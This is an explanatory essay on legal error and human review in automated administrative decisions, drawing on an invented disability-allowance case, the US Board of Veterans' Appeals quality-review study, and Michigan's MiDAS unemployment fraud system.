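# Human error and human oversight in AI-assisted administrative decisions under the rule of law

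## How the law treats mistakes in official decisions

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, under legal powers, about a particular person's rights, duties or benefits, such as whether the person gets a pension, owes money to the state, may remain in the country or qualifies for care at home. Officials once worked these cases out on paper. Many now use software, which may calculate an entitlement from fixed rules, score a claim for risk from patterns in old files, or draft part of the decision. When critics object that the software will make mistakes, agencies and legislators usually answer that a person checks the output.

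The value of that answer depends on what counts as a mistake and on the legal consequences when an official makes one. Lawyers had worked out much of this before computers, because officials have always made mistakes.

### One refusal, wrong in four ways

In an invented case, Ruth Hallam, a former warehouse worker with a spinal injury, receives a disability allowance. Under the statute, also invented, the allowance goes to people who cannot work full time and whose monthly income, after care costs, is below 1,400 euros. The agency may waive the income limit in cases of hardship. At the yearly check, an official writes to her that her income is 1,520 euros and that the agency will stop paying the allowance.

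The decision on Ruth Hallam's claim may rest on a mistake of fact. Perhaps the payroll register has merged her record with that of someone with the same name, and she really earns 1,320 euros. If the income figure is right, but she spends 200 euros a month on care and the official forgot the deduction, that is a mistake of law. If she has no care costs, the decision depends on hardship. An official who knows that she will lose her adapted flat, but dismisses this in half a sentence because other claimants are worse off, makes a mistake of judgement. Mistakes of judgement are the hardest to prove, since two careful officials can weigh the same hardship differently.

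Finally, the official may never have shown her the payroll record or asked her about it. That is a mistake of procedure, and the refusal could still be the right outcome. But she is the one person who would have known at once about the other Ruth Hallam, so not asking her may be why nobody noticed the mistake of fact.

### Errors that happen once and errors that repeat

An official who forgets the care costs makes an individual error, which is confined to one decision. An error is systemic when someone has built it into a rule, dataset or program, such as a program with no field for care costs. The error then recurs in every case where the rule, dataset or program is used.

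Nathalie Smuha's *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (2024) describes two American examples. In Idaho, a statistical model set care budgets for disabled adults, and some of its coefficients had the wrong sign. A record of "other neurological impairment" lowered a person's budget by $8,095, and a high need for help with feeding lowered it by $5,715. The flaw came to light in a class action, after people's budgets had fallen. Indiana's system was planned from 2006 to automate eligibility checks for Medicaid and food stamps. Its rigid rules treated any departure from the application process, even a missed call from a caseworker, as a refusal to cooperate, which led to a denial. Smuha says she chose her cases because they put the rule of law at risk, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

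Systemic errors can occur without computers. Smuha also recounts how people at the Dutch tax authority chose to read the statute on childcare allowance as all or nothing. Parents who had acted in good faith but could not prove all their hours or their own contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance. Australia's Robodebt scheme combined an unlawful method of calculating debts with a computer that applied it.

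Officials working without software are also an unreliable standard of comparison. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, quotes the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's list of reasons officials depart from the law, which includes mistaken interpretation, prejudice, indifference, stupidity and bribery. Tasioulas also discusses noise in judges' decisions, meaning unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. The same judge may decide differently after a football defeat, some judges are harsher on average than others, and some differ in which cases they consider serious. A program that applies fixed rules removes nearly all of this variation. In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, counts such consistency as a gain for the rule of law, especially in welfare and immigration, where no official could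 compare a new case with all the old ones.

A consistent program also repeats its errors consistently, so someone checking files one at a time may miss them. A scattered mistake tends to look odd beside the neighbouring files, whereas a systemic one looks like the usual practice. Sales similarly argues that bias in opaque systems may be very hard to detect until the system has produced enough decisions for a pattern to emerge.

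### The duties that bear on error

The rule of law requires that public power be used under known law, with reasons, a hearing, independent review and a remedy. Philosophers disagree about how much more it includes. Tasioulas defends a "thin" version limited to formal and procedural standards, against "thick" versions that include human rights or democracy. He relies on Fuller's eight principles, under which laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials must follow them. Smuha works with six principles from European Union law: legality, legal certainty, the prohibition of arbitrariness, equality before the law, judicial review and the separation of powers. For a person who has received a wrong decision, the differences between these lists matter less than a few duties they largely share.

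An official needs legal authority for what she does, so she must apply the statute as it stands. Sales explains that in English law this includes taking the right considerations into account, acting for proper purposes and not fettering one's discretion. Simply endorsing a program's output can be unlawful where the statute calls for a judgement. If an official let a program's "refuse" settle Ruth Hallam's case without considering whether to waive the limit, she would have made an error of law on ordinary English principles, even if a waiver was unlikely.

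Reasons let the affected person find the mistake. If the letter gives the figure of 1,520 euros, Ruth Hallam can compare it with her payslip. If it states only that she does not meet the conditions, she cannot tell from it whether any of the four kinds of error occurred. Under section 39 of the German Administrative Procedure Act, an authority must state the main factual and legal grounds of a written decision. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but one may arise from statute, the court-like nature of a decision or fairness. Sales, a judge, suggested at a conference that where an authority cannot explain how its automated system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and order a human official to make it again. He does not present this as settled law.

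A hearing can give the authority information that is missing from the file. It need not be oral; often the authority only has to tell the person the main points against them and wait for an answer. The German Act lets authorities omit the hearing when they issue decisions with the help of automatic equipment. In such cases they may also leave out the reasons if the individual case does not call for any. The drafters presumably had simple mass notices in mind, but the exception now looks awkward because the safeguards may be weakest where a single mistake can be repeated most often.

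Independent review means that someone outside the agency can examine the decision. ACA-Europe, the association of the EU's supreme administrative courts, traces the German constitutional right of recourse to the courts against public authority to the experience of National Socialism. Independent review can still be narrow. On judicial review, an English court asks whether the procedure was fair, whether the official stayed within the legal limits of the power and whether the result fell within the range of reasonable responses, not whether the agency reached the best result. It does not normally resolve disputes of fact, so it ordinarily hears no oral evidence. Judicial review is therefore poorly suited to the merged payroll record, which is better challenged on appeal to a tribunal that can look at the payslips.

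In the final step, the remedy, a court or agency sets the decision aside, someone decides the case again, and the agency pays the arrears. Back payment repairs much of the harm, but it does not restore a flat the claimant lost in the meantime.

### Why a wrong decision still counts

On the simplest view, a decision that breaches these duties has no legal force. *Validity and Invalidation*, an Oxford thesis by Contreras (2024), describes legal thought as tending toward this view, on which a person creates a valid act only by exercising a power correctly. Ruth Hallam could then ignore the letter and wait for her money. But everyone would have to decide for themselves which official letters to obey, and agencies and claimants would usually disagree.

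In the years after 1918, Adolf Julius Merkl, a pupil of the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen, gave the classic account of how an unlawful decision can still bind people. In Kelsen's theory, a legal norm is valid because a higher norm authorises someone to create it. A benefits decision is valid because a statute empowers the official, and the statute is valid because the constitution empowers parliament. A decision that is unlawful but binding therefore seems contradictory. Merkl's answer was that the statute setting the conditions for a correct decision works alongside other rules, on appeals, deadlines and annulment, which give legal force to decisions that meet only some of those conditions. He called this allowance for error within positive law the error calculus (*Fehlerkalkül*). A legislature can make the allowance large or small, and if it made none, a faulty decision would have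 no legal effect.

Kelsen adopted the idea and later extended it. On his account, the higher norm in effect authorises the official to decide either in the prescribed way or in some other way, but a competent body may annul a decision not made in the prescribed way. Critics object that this seems to turn a breach of the statute into something the statute permits. The reply is that the two ways are not equal, because only the irregular one exposes the decision to annulment. Merkl's version does not need this reply. Fritz Sander, a member of the same circle, attacked Merkl in a long and bitter dispute, which *»Rechtswidriges Recht«* (Garcia Cadore, 2024) reconstructs. The central question was who decides whether a legal ruling is lawful, and with what consequences. In practice, the agency's view governs a claimant's case until a body with the power to set it aside does so.

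The German Act reads almost like an application of Merkl's theory. Under section 43, a decision takes effect when the authority notifies the person, and it remains effective until someone withdraws or annuls it or it expires. Only a void decision has no effect from the start. A teaching text from the legal publisher Mohr Siebeck (2026) attributes this to legal certainty, since even an unlawful decision becomes final unless it is void or an exception applies. The Act sorts defects by their legal consequences.

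| Section | Defect and consequence | How it might arise in the invented refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Obvious slip of typing or arithmetic: the authority may correct it at any time | The letter has 15,200 euros where the file has 1,520 |
| 44 | Very grave and apparent error: the decision is void | The letter does not show which authority issued it |
| 45 | Missing reasons or hearing: the authority may supply them later, even during court proceedings | The agency shows her the payroll record only after she sues |
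| 46 | Breach of procedure, form or local competence that evidently did not influence the result: no annulment on that ground alone | The wrong district office decided, but nobody disputes the income and no hardship arises |
| 48 | Unlawful but effective: the authority may withdraw the decision, even after the time for appeal has passed | The official forgot the care costs |

Forgetting Ruth Hallam's care costs therefore falls well short of making the decision void, even though she would lose her allowance as a result. The threshold in section 44 is high because no court is needed to remove a void decision, so the error must be plain to anyone who considers the circumstances.

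Section 48 also covers errors in the citizen's favour. If the agency had wrongly paid the allowance and she had spent it in good faith, it generally could not withdraw the decision. She would lose that protection if she had obtained the money by deception or with substantially incorrect information, or if she had known of the mistake or missed it through gross negligence.

### Mistakes that make no difference

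Common-law courts start closer to the view that Contreras describes. They traditionally distinguished mistakes that an official makes within the limits of a power from jurisdictional errors, which take the official outside those limits and deprive the decision of legal force. In England, the House of Lords widened jurisdictional error so far in *Anisminic v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1969) that it came to cover nearly every error of law. Australian courts have kept the distinction, and their High Court held in *Minister for Immigration v Bhardwaj* (2002) that a decision affected by jurisdictional error is legally no decision at all.

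The difference from German law is smaller than this suggests, because someone still has to persuade a court that the decision is invalid, and in the meantime the agency acts on it. Courts and legislatures have also added tests of whether the mistake mattered. In *Hossain v Minister for Immigration* (2018), the Australian High Court held that a breach ordinarily amounts to jurisdictional error only if it was material, that is, if compliance could have led to a different decision. In England and Wales, since 2015, a court must generally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different. American courts apply a harmless error rule, and in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a veterans' benefits case, the Supreme Court held that the person challenging the decision normally has to show that the error caused harm.

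The choice of test matters only in some versions of the invented case. Suppose the agency never asked Ruth Hallam about the payroll record. If the record belonged to another woman, her answer would have changed the result, and the refusal would be set aside under any of these tests. If the record was right, she had no care costs, and hardship was out of the question, the refusal would probably stand under all of them. If hardship was arguable, the result could depend on the test. A German court could hardly find it evident that hearing her would have made no difference, and an Australian court would ask only whether it could have made one. An English court would have to estimate how likely the official was to refuse anyway.

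(German benefits law is stricter on this particular point than the general Act. Social Code Book X, which governs procedure for benefits there, does not let a court treat a missing hearing as harmless unless the authority has made good the omission.)

These tests reflect a disagreement about what reasons and hearings are for. Tasioulas cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who thinks the result matters, not how a judge or machine reached it. On that view, a harmless error is no loss. Sales, by contrast, holds that the legitimacy of some decisions may depend as much on an open process as on the outcome. Even someone who cares only about outcomes has reason for caution, because a court that calls an error harmless must guess what a proper procedure was meant to find out.

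### How wrong decisions become final

A claimant who could win on any of these grounds still loses if she files late. In England an application for judicial review must come promptly and in any event within three months. Under the American Social Security Act a claimant has sixty days from the mailing of the final decision to go to court, unless the agency grants more time. The agency's findings of fact then bind the court if substantial evidence supports them. These limits fall hardest on people who do not know that anything is wrong, and few recipients of a letter could know about a systemic error in a program.

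German benefits law is unusually generous in correcting official mistakes. The Federal Employment Agency's internal instructions, *Fachliche Weisungen Zehntes Buch Sozialgesetzbuch* (2018), reproduce section 44 of Social Code Book X with commentary for officials. Under that section, if officials withheld a benefit because they applied the law wrongly or relied on wrong facts, the agency must withdraw the refusal even after it has become final. The general Administrative Procedure Act allows withdrawal but does not require it. The agency then pays arrears for up to four years, counted from the start of the year in which the person applied for the correction. For example, an application made on 30 December 2018 could cover arrears from 1 January 2014.

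The generosity of section 44 has limits, some of which depend on the kind of error. A purely formal defect, such as a missing hearing, does not reopen a final refusal. Officials must act on an unlawful refusal when they come across one, but they have no duty to search their files regularly. A special rule applies in employment promotion when the agency has misread a provision throughout the country. If the Federal Social Court's settled case law contradicts the agency's reading, the agency corrects final decisions only from the date of that case law, but corrects decisions still open to challenge for the past as well. An individual error therefore brings up to four years of arrears, while a nationwide misreading may bring less to those who did not appeal. The rule protects the budget and may have been the only way to make a generous section 44 affordable, but it means that a systemic error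 of law can cost the state less than the same number of separate errors.

### What another safeguard is worth

If late correction is this uneven, much depends on the care taken before a decision. The leading American case on how much care the state owes is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency sent George Eldridge, who received disability benefits, a questionnaire and consulted his doctors. It then told him that it proposed to end the payments and invited a written reply. He replied that he was still disabled, but the payments ended. The statute offered an evidentiary hearing only after the cut-off, and Eldridge claimed that the Constitution entitled him to one beforehand.

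The Court restated that people must be heard at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner, and named three factors for deciding what this requires. Judges consider the private interest at stake, and the risk that existing procedures will wrongly deprive someone of it together with the probable value of any additional safeguard. They weigh these against the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort the safeguard would require. Eldridge lost, although six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing close to a trial before an agency stopped welfare payments. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, eligibility for disability benefits, unlike eligibility for welfare, did not depend on need.

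Ruth Hallam's allowance does depend on need, so her private interest is closer to the one in *Goldberg*. The value of a safeguard is harder to judge, and it depends on the error. Sending her the payroll record would take little effort and would expose the merged record. A second official reading the same file would see the same wrong figure, but might notice the forgotten care costs if the receipts were there. A conversation would help most with hardship. None of these steps does much about a program that has no field for care costs, unless the person taking the step knows the statute and is allowed to depart from the program.

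Suppose, for illustration, that the agency proposes 10,000 refusals a year and 600 of them are wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects) of 50 per cent corrects 300 of them. If the same reviewer has a false correction rate (the share of right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong) of 2 per cent, 188 of the 9,400 correct refusals become payments that were not owed. The Court's scheme would count the 300 towards the value of the safeguard and the 188 among its costs to the government. If 500 of the 600 errors come from the missing field and no reviewer notices them, the same reviewer still catches half of the remaining 100, but the overall catch rate drops from 50 to about 8 per cent.

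A court that applies the test needs numbers like these but rarely has them, because an agency knows mainly about errors that someone has already found. The administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the test also values procedure too narrowly, as a means to accuracy, and neglects the dignity of the person the state is judging. Both objections have force, but the test is still useful because anyone who proposes a safeguard must name the errors it would prevent.

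### Review before the decision, appeal after it

In human review, a person examines a proposed decision before it takes effect. An appeal comes after the decision, when the person affected asks the agency, a tribunal or a court to reconsider it. In Eldridge's case, a federal examiner reviewed the state agency's determination before the benefits stopped, and Eldridge could then ask for reconsideration and a full hearing. The Supreme Court noted that federal examiners usually accepted the state's determinations. A reviewer can look at every case but often has only the file. An appeal body can hear the claimant, but only if the claimant appeals.

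Designers often speak of a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a system's output takes effect only after a person acts on it, even if only by clicking once. Meaningful human review also requires that the reviewer have the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. In the Hallam case, the reviewer would need access to the payroll data behind the 1,520 euros, more than a minute to examine it, knowledge of the rule on care costs, and authority to pay the allowance although the program has refused it. Replacing the output with a different result is called an override. Legislators and courts, especially in Europe, have their own tests for when a person's part in a decision counts.

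A reviewer with all of these advantages may still accept the system's output. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Smuha also mentions performance targets that reward speed, too little information about how the system works, and deference to its apparent mathematical authority. Departing from an output also typically takes an extra step, she adds, such as writing a justification. An official who sees an error but lets it pass because the justification would take twenty minutes is not showing a bias in judgement, so training will not help much, though a lighter caseload might.

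Finding an error and correcting it are therefore separate tasks, and a reviewer may be able to do only one of them. The official who notices the missing deduction may have nowhere to enter it, while the official with full power to override may never learn that a second Ruth Hallam exists. An agency that promises human review should be able to say which errors of fact, law, judgement and procedure, individual or systemic, its reviewers can find, and which of those they can correct.

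## Human review of human decisions: the US Board of Veterans' Appeals

Colleagues and superiors were checking officials' decisions long before officials had software, so the record of people reviewing people is a natural baseline for people reviewing machines. The most careful measurement of human review comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputed claims within the US Department of Veterans Affairs, mostly for disability benefits. People wrote the decisions there and other people reviewed them, with no software proposing the result.

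### Judges, drafts and second readers

A veteran who believes that an illness or injury came from military service files a claim with a regional office. If the office denies the claim or rates the disability too low, the veteran can appeal to the Board, and then to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the Department of Veterans Affairs. The court can affirm the Board's decision, reverse it, or remand it, sending it back for more work and usually a new decision. The Board hears appeals, but the check on its judges' drafts is human review because it happens before a decision takes effect.

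The judges work under pressure. Daniel Ho and David Marcus, two law professors who studied the Board, write that each judge handles 25 to 30 cases a week and that a typical case has thousands of pages of exhibits (*When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article on the site of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research). One judge told them he now had to sign decisions that he would never have signed in earlier years.

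Judges who hear similar cases also differ widely. In one Social Security hearing office, one judge granted 89 per cent of claims and another granted 19 per cent, although both served the same claimant population (Ho, Marcus and Ray, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, 2021). Jerry Mashaw, the critic of the *Mathews* test, had documented such inconsistency by 1978. He concluded that individual appeals do very little to reduce it and that agencies should check the quality of their own work, as Ho recounted in *Managing Federal Agency Adjudication Programs* (2020), a panel transcript from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency concerned with procedure.

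The Board began such a programme in fiscal year 1998. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, reviewers checked whether the judge had addressed every issue in each draft, accounted for all the evidence, set out the applicable law, explained how the facts and the law led to the result, dealt with due process points such as requests for a hearing, and followed the required format. A draft that failed any of these six checks counted as inaccurate in the Board's statistics.

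Full-time staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10 per cent of draft decisions. They wrote a memorandum to the judge only when they found a legal error, and the judge then decided whether to correct the draft before the Board issued it.

### What the lottery made visible

The Board chose at random which drafts went to the attorneys for review, so with enough cases the reviewed and unreviewed groups were alike in difficulty, in the judges who wrote them and in everything else that might affect an appeal. Any later difference between the groups could then be attributed to the review. Without random selection, comparing reviewed with unreviewed decisions is usually a poor way to measure the effect of review. If supervisors pick the difficult files for review, for example, the court will send more of those files back, even if the reviewers improved every one.

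In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used this administrative accident as an experiment, with internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. One of the researchers, David Ames, had been chief of the Board's quality review office. They found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed decisions or how often the court sent them back. The estimates were precise, so a shortage of data does not explain the result.

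Part of the explanation could be that the attorneys rarely objected. Over these years the Board reported that between 91 and 95 per cent of sampled drafts were free of error, which implies 5 to 9 memoranda for every 100 drafts. If the court would have remanded every flawed draft and the judges had repaired them all, remands among the reviewed decisions that veterans appealed would have fallen by 5 to 9 percentage points. The attorneys reviewed some 30,000 drafts, and if veterans appealed a tenth of them, a fall of that size would have been several times larger than chance variation. On these rough figures, a low rate of objections is not a sufficient explanation. Judges must also have left some flaws in place, or repaired drafts must have been remanded for other reasons. The second is plausible because the average appealed compensation case contained three contested issues, by GAO's count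 around 2000.

The comparison would miss a judge who learned from one memorandum and wrote better drafts from then on, because reviewed and unreviewed decisions would improve together and the gap between them would stay at zero. Officials do sometimes learn this way. At the panel where Ho spoke, the law professor Melissa Wasserman reported some evidence that patent examiners with unusually high or low grant rates move toward the middle after the patent office's appeal board reverses them. The court's treatment of the Board shows little sign of such learning. In 1999 and 2000 the court remanded or reversed, at least in part, about 67 per cent of the Board decisions it decided on the merits. Between 2019 and 2022 it sent back more than 80 per cent of appealed cases at least in part, though the two figures were counted differently.

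### One programme with two purposes

Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme probably failed by design. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires federal agencies to report measures of their performance, and the Board reported the share of sampled drafts without errors. It cited this score in annual reports and at congressional hearings. Each error the reviewing attorneys found lowered the score, so lenient reviewing improved it.

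At the ACUS panel, Ho said the standard that reviewers applied then evolved until it was quite distinct from the one an appeals court would use. Ho and Marcus reported that, for the same decisions, the Board's reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the rate at which the court found it. If the court was right, the reviewers caught at most about 17 per cent of these errors. The court sent back nearly three-quarters of the decisions that reviewers had declared free of error and veterans then appealed, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*. In the same article, Ames complained that talented attorneys had spent their time on "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors.

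Ames once ran the office he was writing about, and old disputes may have influenced his account. But the department's own general counsel also questioned the accuracy figures in 2010, because remand rates were so high. Ames's account could be true even if no one cheated. Reviewers have a good reason to be lenient, since a reviewer who objects whenever she reads a medical record differently from the judge is in effect replacing the judge. This makes it hard to tell when leniency has become a way of protecting the score.

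GAO auditors had pushed in the same direction in 2002, when they criticised the Board's score as too low because reviewers counted formatting errors that would never lead the court to reverse or remand. Without those errors, the 2001 score would have been 92 per cent instead of 87. The criticism was sound, since a misspelling should not count as much as a missed piece of evidence. But excluding trivial errors also raises the score, and people outside the agency cannot easily tell whether its reviewers are also excluding non-trivial ones.

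### What a remand measures

The study's conclusion relies on appeals and remands as signs of error, but both are imperfect. Only veterans who received less than the maximum benefit can appeal to the court, so it never reviews cases in which the Board paid too much. Veterans who have no lawyer or are unwilling to wait years longer may not appeal a wrongful denial. According to Ho, the reviewers found fairly high error rates in decisions that nobody appealed.

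For the same reason, a high accuracy score is less clearly at odds with a high remand rate than it seems. Veterans appealed about one decision in ten around 2000. If the court had sent back two-thirds of those, it would have remanded fewer than 7 decisions in every 100. That would fit a score of 92 per cent if nearly every wrong decision had been appealed. The evidence that undermines the score is the comparison on the same decisions, where reviewers and the court looked at the same text.

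The Board's own objections appear in an appendix to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda 2023), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee. It argued that remands mostly come from joint motions, in which the veteran's representative and the department's lawyers agree to send a case back and the court's clerk approves this without a judge examining it. Reversals number one or two dozen a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. Court officials responded to part of this, telling GAO that a joint motion generally involves an admission that the department made a factual or legal error, or that a decision needs more information.

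Both sides can be right, because a remand does not necessarily mean that the Board reached the wrong result. About three-quarters of the reasons for remand that GAO analysed concerned inadequate explanation. In those cases the Board breached its duty to give reasons, but a properly explained decision might still refuse the claim. The study therefore shows that review did not reduce the defects the court acts on, but it cannot show how many veterans were wrongly refused money. The same caution applies to reversal rates elsewhere, including those for fraud findings in Michigan's unemployment insurance.

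The result also concerns a narrow kind of review. The attorneys looked for clear legal errors and left questions about how to weigh the evidence, such as how severely a back injury limits someone, to the judge. They could recommend changes but not make them. The veterans' data don't show whether a reviewer who could reweigh the evidence and replace the decision would do better or worse.

### The audit of 2023 and the Board's response

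GAO discussed the programme again in its November 2023 testimony. By then reviewers were sampling about 300 drafts a month and flagging only errors that the Board calls "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' discretion. A memorandum went out only if the chief and most of the review attorneys agreed. In fiscal year 2022 they flagged 144 (8.1 per cent) of the 1,779 drafts sampled under the newer of the Board's two appeal procedures.

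Curda reported that judges could adopt the correction, ask for reconsideration or ignore the memorandum, and that the Board did not check which they did. The Board did not know whether reviewers' findings had led to any corrected decisions. It had also lost the original error data for two of the four years under audit, and one official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked the work. Most of the judges and attorneys in GAO's discussion groups still found the feedback generally helpful, which shows that people inside a review process may be able to tell little about its effect.

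The most common error, unnecessarily returning a case to the regional office, made up 31 per cent of errors from 2020 to 2022. Board officials suspected that judges were carrying over rules from the old appeal procedure, mistakenly believing that this helped the veteran. If so, this was a systemic error of law that had spread among human judges, and correcting it by sending memoranda to individual judges would have been slow. GAO recommended that the Board study whether its judges decide consistently, partly to find misunderstandings of this sort. The Board refused, arguing that judges must be free to differ. GAO replied that it did not want to force agreement, and that some differences between judges may come from misreading the law.

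The Board did act on other recommendations. The follow-up notes to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) describe a written procedure of December 2024, under which an official in the budget office certifies the calculation and the data. The Board also gave its "accuracy rate" a more modest name, "quality assurance rate". Judges now have 10 days to reply to a memorandum and say whether they will make the correction, and the Board tracks their answers as a "compliance rate". Officials said in 2025 that this rate was high. However, it records only what judges say they have done or will do, so it can be high even if reviewers miss most of the errors the court would find. By July 2025 GAO had closed these two recommendations, but two others, on the causes of common errors and on consistency, remained open.

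### The arithmetic of review

Whether any review improves decisions depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong before review, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false correction rate. Reviewers miss a share 1 − *r* of the wrong decisions, so wrong decisions that survive amount to *e*(1 − *r*) of the total. The right decisions make up 1 − *e* of the total, and reviewers spoil a share *f* of them, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

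*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *er* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, that is, if reviewers repair more decisions than they spoil.

In a hypothetical agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year, reviewers read every decision, catch 40 per cent of the wrong ones and wrongly change 3 per cent of the right ones. The table compares two starting points.

| | 8% wrong at the start | 2% wrong at the start |
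|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 3,200 | 800 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 2,760 | 2,940 |
| Wrong after review | 7,560 | 4,140 |
| Error rate after review | 7.56% | 4.14% |

When the initial error rate is higher, reviewers change 5,960 decisions but barely change the error rate. When it is lower, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, more than double the error rate. Review breaks even when the initial error rate is *f*/(*r* + *f*), here just under 7 per cent. Below that, the agency would make fewer mistakes without review.

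Reviewers can lower *f* by objecting only when they are certain, as the Board's do, but this also lowers *r*. Suppose that very cautious reviewers in the same agency catch only 5 per cent of errors and spoil one right decision in a thousand. Starting from an error rate of 8 per cent, they leave 7.69 per cent, nearly the same as the bolder team. Starting from 2 per cent, they barely lower the rate. Such caution prevents review from doing harm where errors are rare, but wastes reviewers' time where errors are common. Reviewers would do better with the kinds of files that often go wrong, because *e* is higher there. Ho, Marcus and Ray note that simple random sampling can use up reviewers' time on cases with low error rates.

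Sampling also reduces the direct benefit of review. If the bolder team reads only 5 per cent of the 100,000 decisions, it sees 5,000. At an 8 per cent error rate, it corrects 160 and introduces errors into 138, a net gain of 22. ACUS (2021) accordingly described quality assurance systems as not mainly concerned with correcting individual cases. Random audits, which reformers also propose for automated decisions, must be justified by what the agency learns and then changes. The Board's programme combined sampling with case-by-case memoranda, and for years the Board knew little about the results of either.

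The Board itself could not have filled in the formula. It could count the errors its attorneys flagged, but to estimate *e* and *r* it would have needed a stricter standard for comparison. The only one available was the court's, and the court reviewed a small and unrepresentative share of the cases. There is even less evidence on *f*. Judges asked for reconsideration about once a month, and reviewers occasionally withdrew the finding. This suggests few disputes, but it could equally mean that judges did not bother to ask.

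The formula also gives every error the same weight. A wrong refusal can leave a disabled person without rent money, while a wrong payment costs the budget, and an agency may care more about one than the other. It can act on that preference through its choice of files to review, without stating it openly. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration aimed a review programme at judges particularly inclined to grant benefits. Reviewers who see only grants can correct wrong payments or turn right payments into wrong refusals, but they can never correct a wrong refusal. Litigation and a political backlash ended the programme.

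## Fraud findings with and without an investigator: Michigan unemployment insurance

Like the Social Security Administration in the early 1980s, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency thought its officials were too generous, but it responded by changing the first decision instead of the review. Around 2010, auditors told the agency that its staff were too reluctant to accuse claimants of fraud and that this might have cost $158 million to $278 million in overpayments over three years, the news outlet Bridge Michigan reported in 2020. The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions recommended automation to overcome this reluctance, and the software company FAST Enterprises built the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

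MiDAS went live on 1 October 2013. Until August 2015 it could take a case from the first suspicion to the collection of a debt without any employee's involvement. It reached its fraud findings by fixed if-then rules that people had written. Investigators also handled some cases, so Michigan looks like a natural test of what a person adds.

### From a mismatch to a debt

Michigan law defines unemployment fraud in two parts. The claimant must have been overpaid, and an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission must have caused the overpayment. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* gives the clearest account of how MiDAS handled the two parts. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued it in December 2020, in a lawsuit by five former claimants.

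MiDAS first compared a claimant's benefits with the wages that employers had reported under the same Social Security number. The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. When an employer gave only a total for the quarter, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks, a practice known as income spreading. Someone who had no work for eight weeks and then earned $5,200 over the rest of the quarter would appear to have earned $400 every week, including the eight for which she had truthfully reported no earnings. According to the agency's notice to Khadija Cole, one of the five, she had earned the same $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in the spring of 2014. The agency concluded that it had overpaid her by $362 a week, or $4,706 in all.

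When MiDAS detected a mismatch, it flagged the claim and sent the claimant a questionnaire. The agency asked whether she had intentionally given false information, and had her choose from eight answers to explain why she believed she was entitled to benefits. Claimants who had opted for paperless contact got an email telling them to check their online account, with no mention of fraud. The others got a letter at their last known address. MiDAS searched claims up to six years old, so some recipients had stopped claiming long before and had little reason to check their account.

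Paperless claimants had 10 days to answer, and claimants on paper had 14. If no answer arrived, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. An answer could lead to the same result. MiDAS found fraud whenever a claimant chose "I needed the money" or the option that someone else had filed the claim or reported for her, even if she had denied any intent in her answer to the first question. The program could not examine intent, the second part of the legal definition, and its finding on the first part was only a guess where it had spread income.

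MiDAS then issued two notices with the same title and form number but often different case numbers, and neither referred to the other. The first gave a reason for the overpayment. The second accused the claimant of intentional deception without explaining why the agency believed this. A list of overpayments followed, with interest of 1 per cent a month and a penalty of twice the overpayment, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. Cole's overpayment of $4,706 led to a penalty of $18,824.

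The claimant had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, who hears disputes with agencies. After that, MiDAS demanded payment and arranged to intercept the claimant's tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages. Steve Gray, who then ran an advocacy project for unemployed workers, told Rebecca Kruth in *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* that the agency did not need a court order to do this.

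### What the investigators did

The plaintiffs first claimed that people rarely took part in these decisions, but later dropped that claim and argued that the human oversight was cursory. MiDAS logged each stage of a case with an employee's user name, or with the word "batch" if the program had acted alone. Employees could carry out any stage except producing the questionnaire. But when they decided whether a claimant had committed fraud, they used the same decision paths as the program.

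Hyon Pak, another plaintiff, answered three paper questionnaires in September 2012, before MiDAS existed, and ignored two more that he apparently took for duplicates. In December 2014 an employee typed in his answers and opened the fraud cases. About four hours later "batch" closed them. One employee testified that she saw no evidence in the file of an automatic decision, and another swore that she had decided the cases herself. The agency eventually reversed the fraud findings.

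In Michelle Davison's case, "batch" made only one entry in the relevant period. A claims examiner swore that he had decided the case and that his manager had approved the decision. Although two officials were involved, the finding of intent rested on Davison's failure to answer a questionnaire. The agency had mailed it to an address where, she testified, she was probably no longer living. When she telephoned two months later and gave the address of a homeless shelter, nobody resent the questionnaire. Davison won a late appeal in May 2017.

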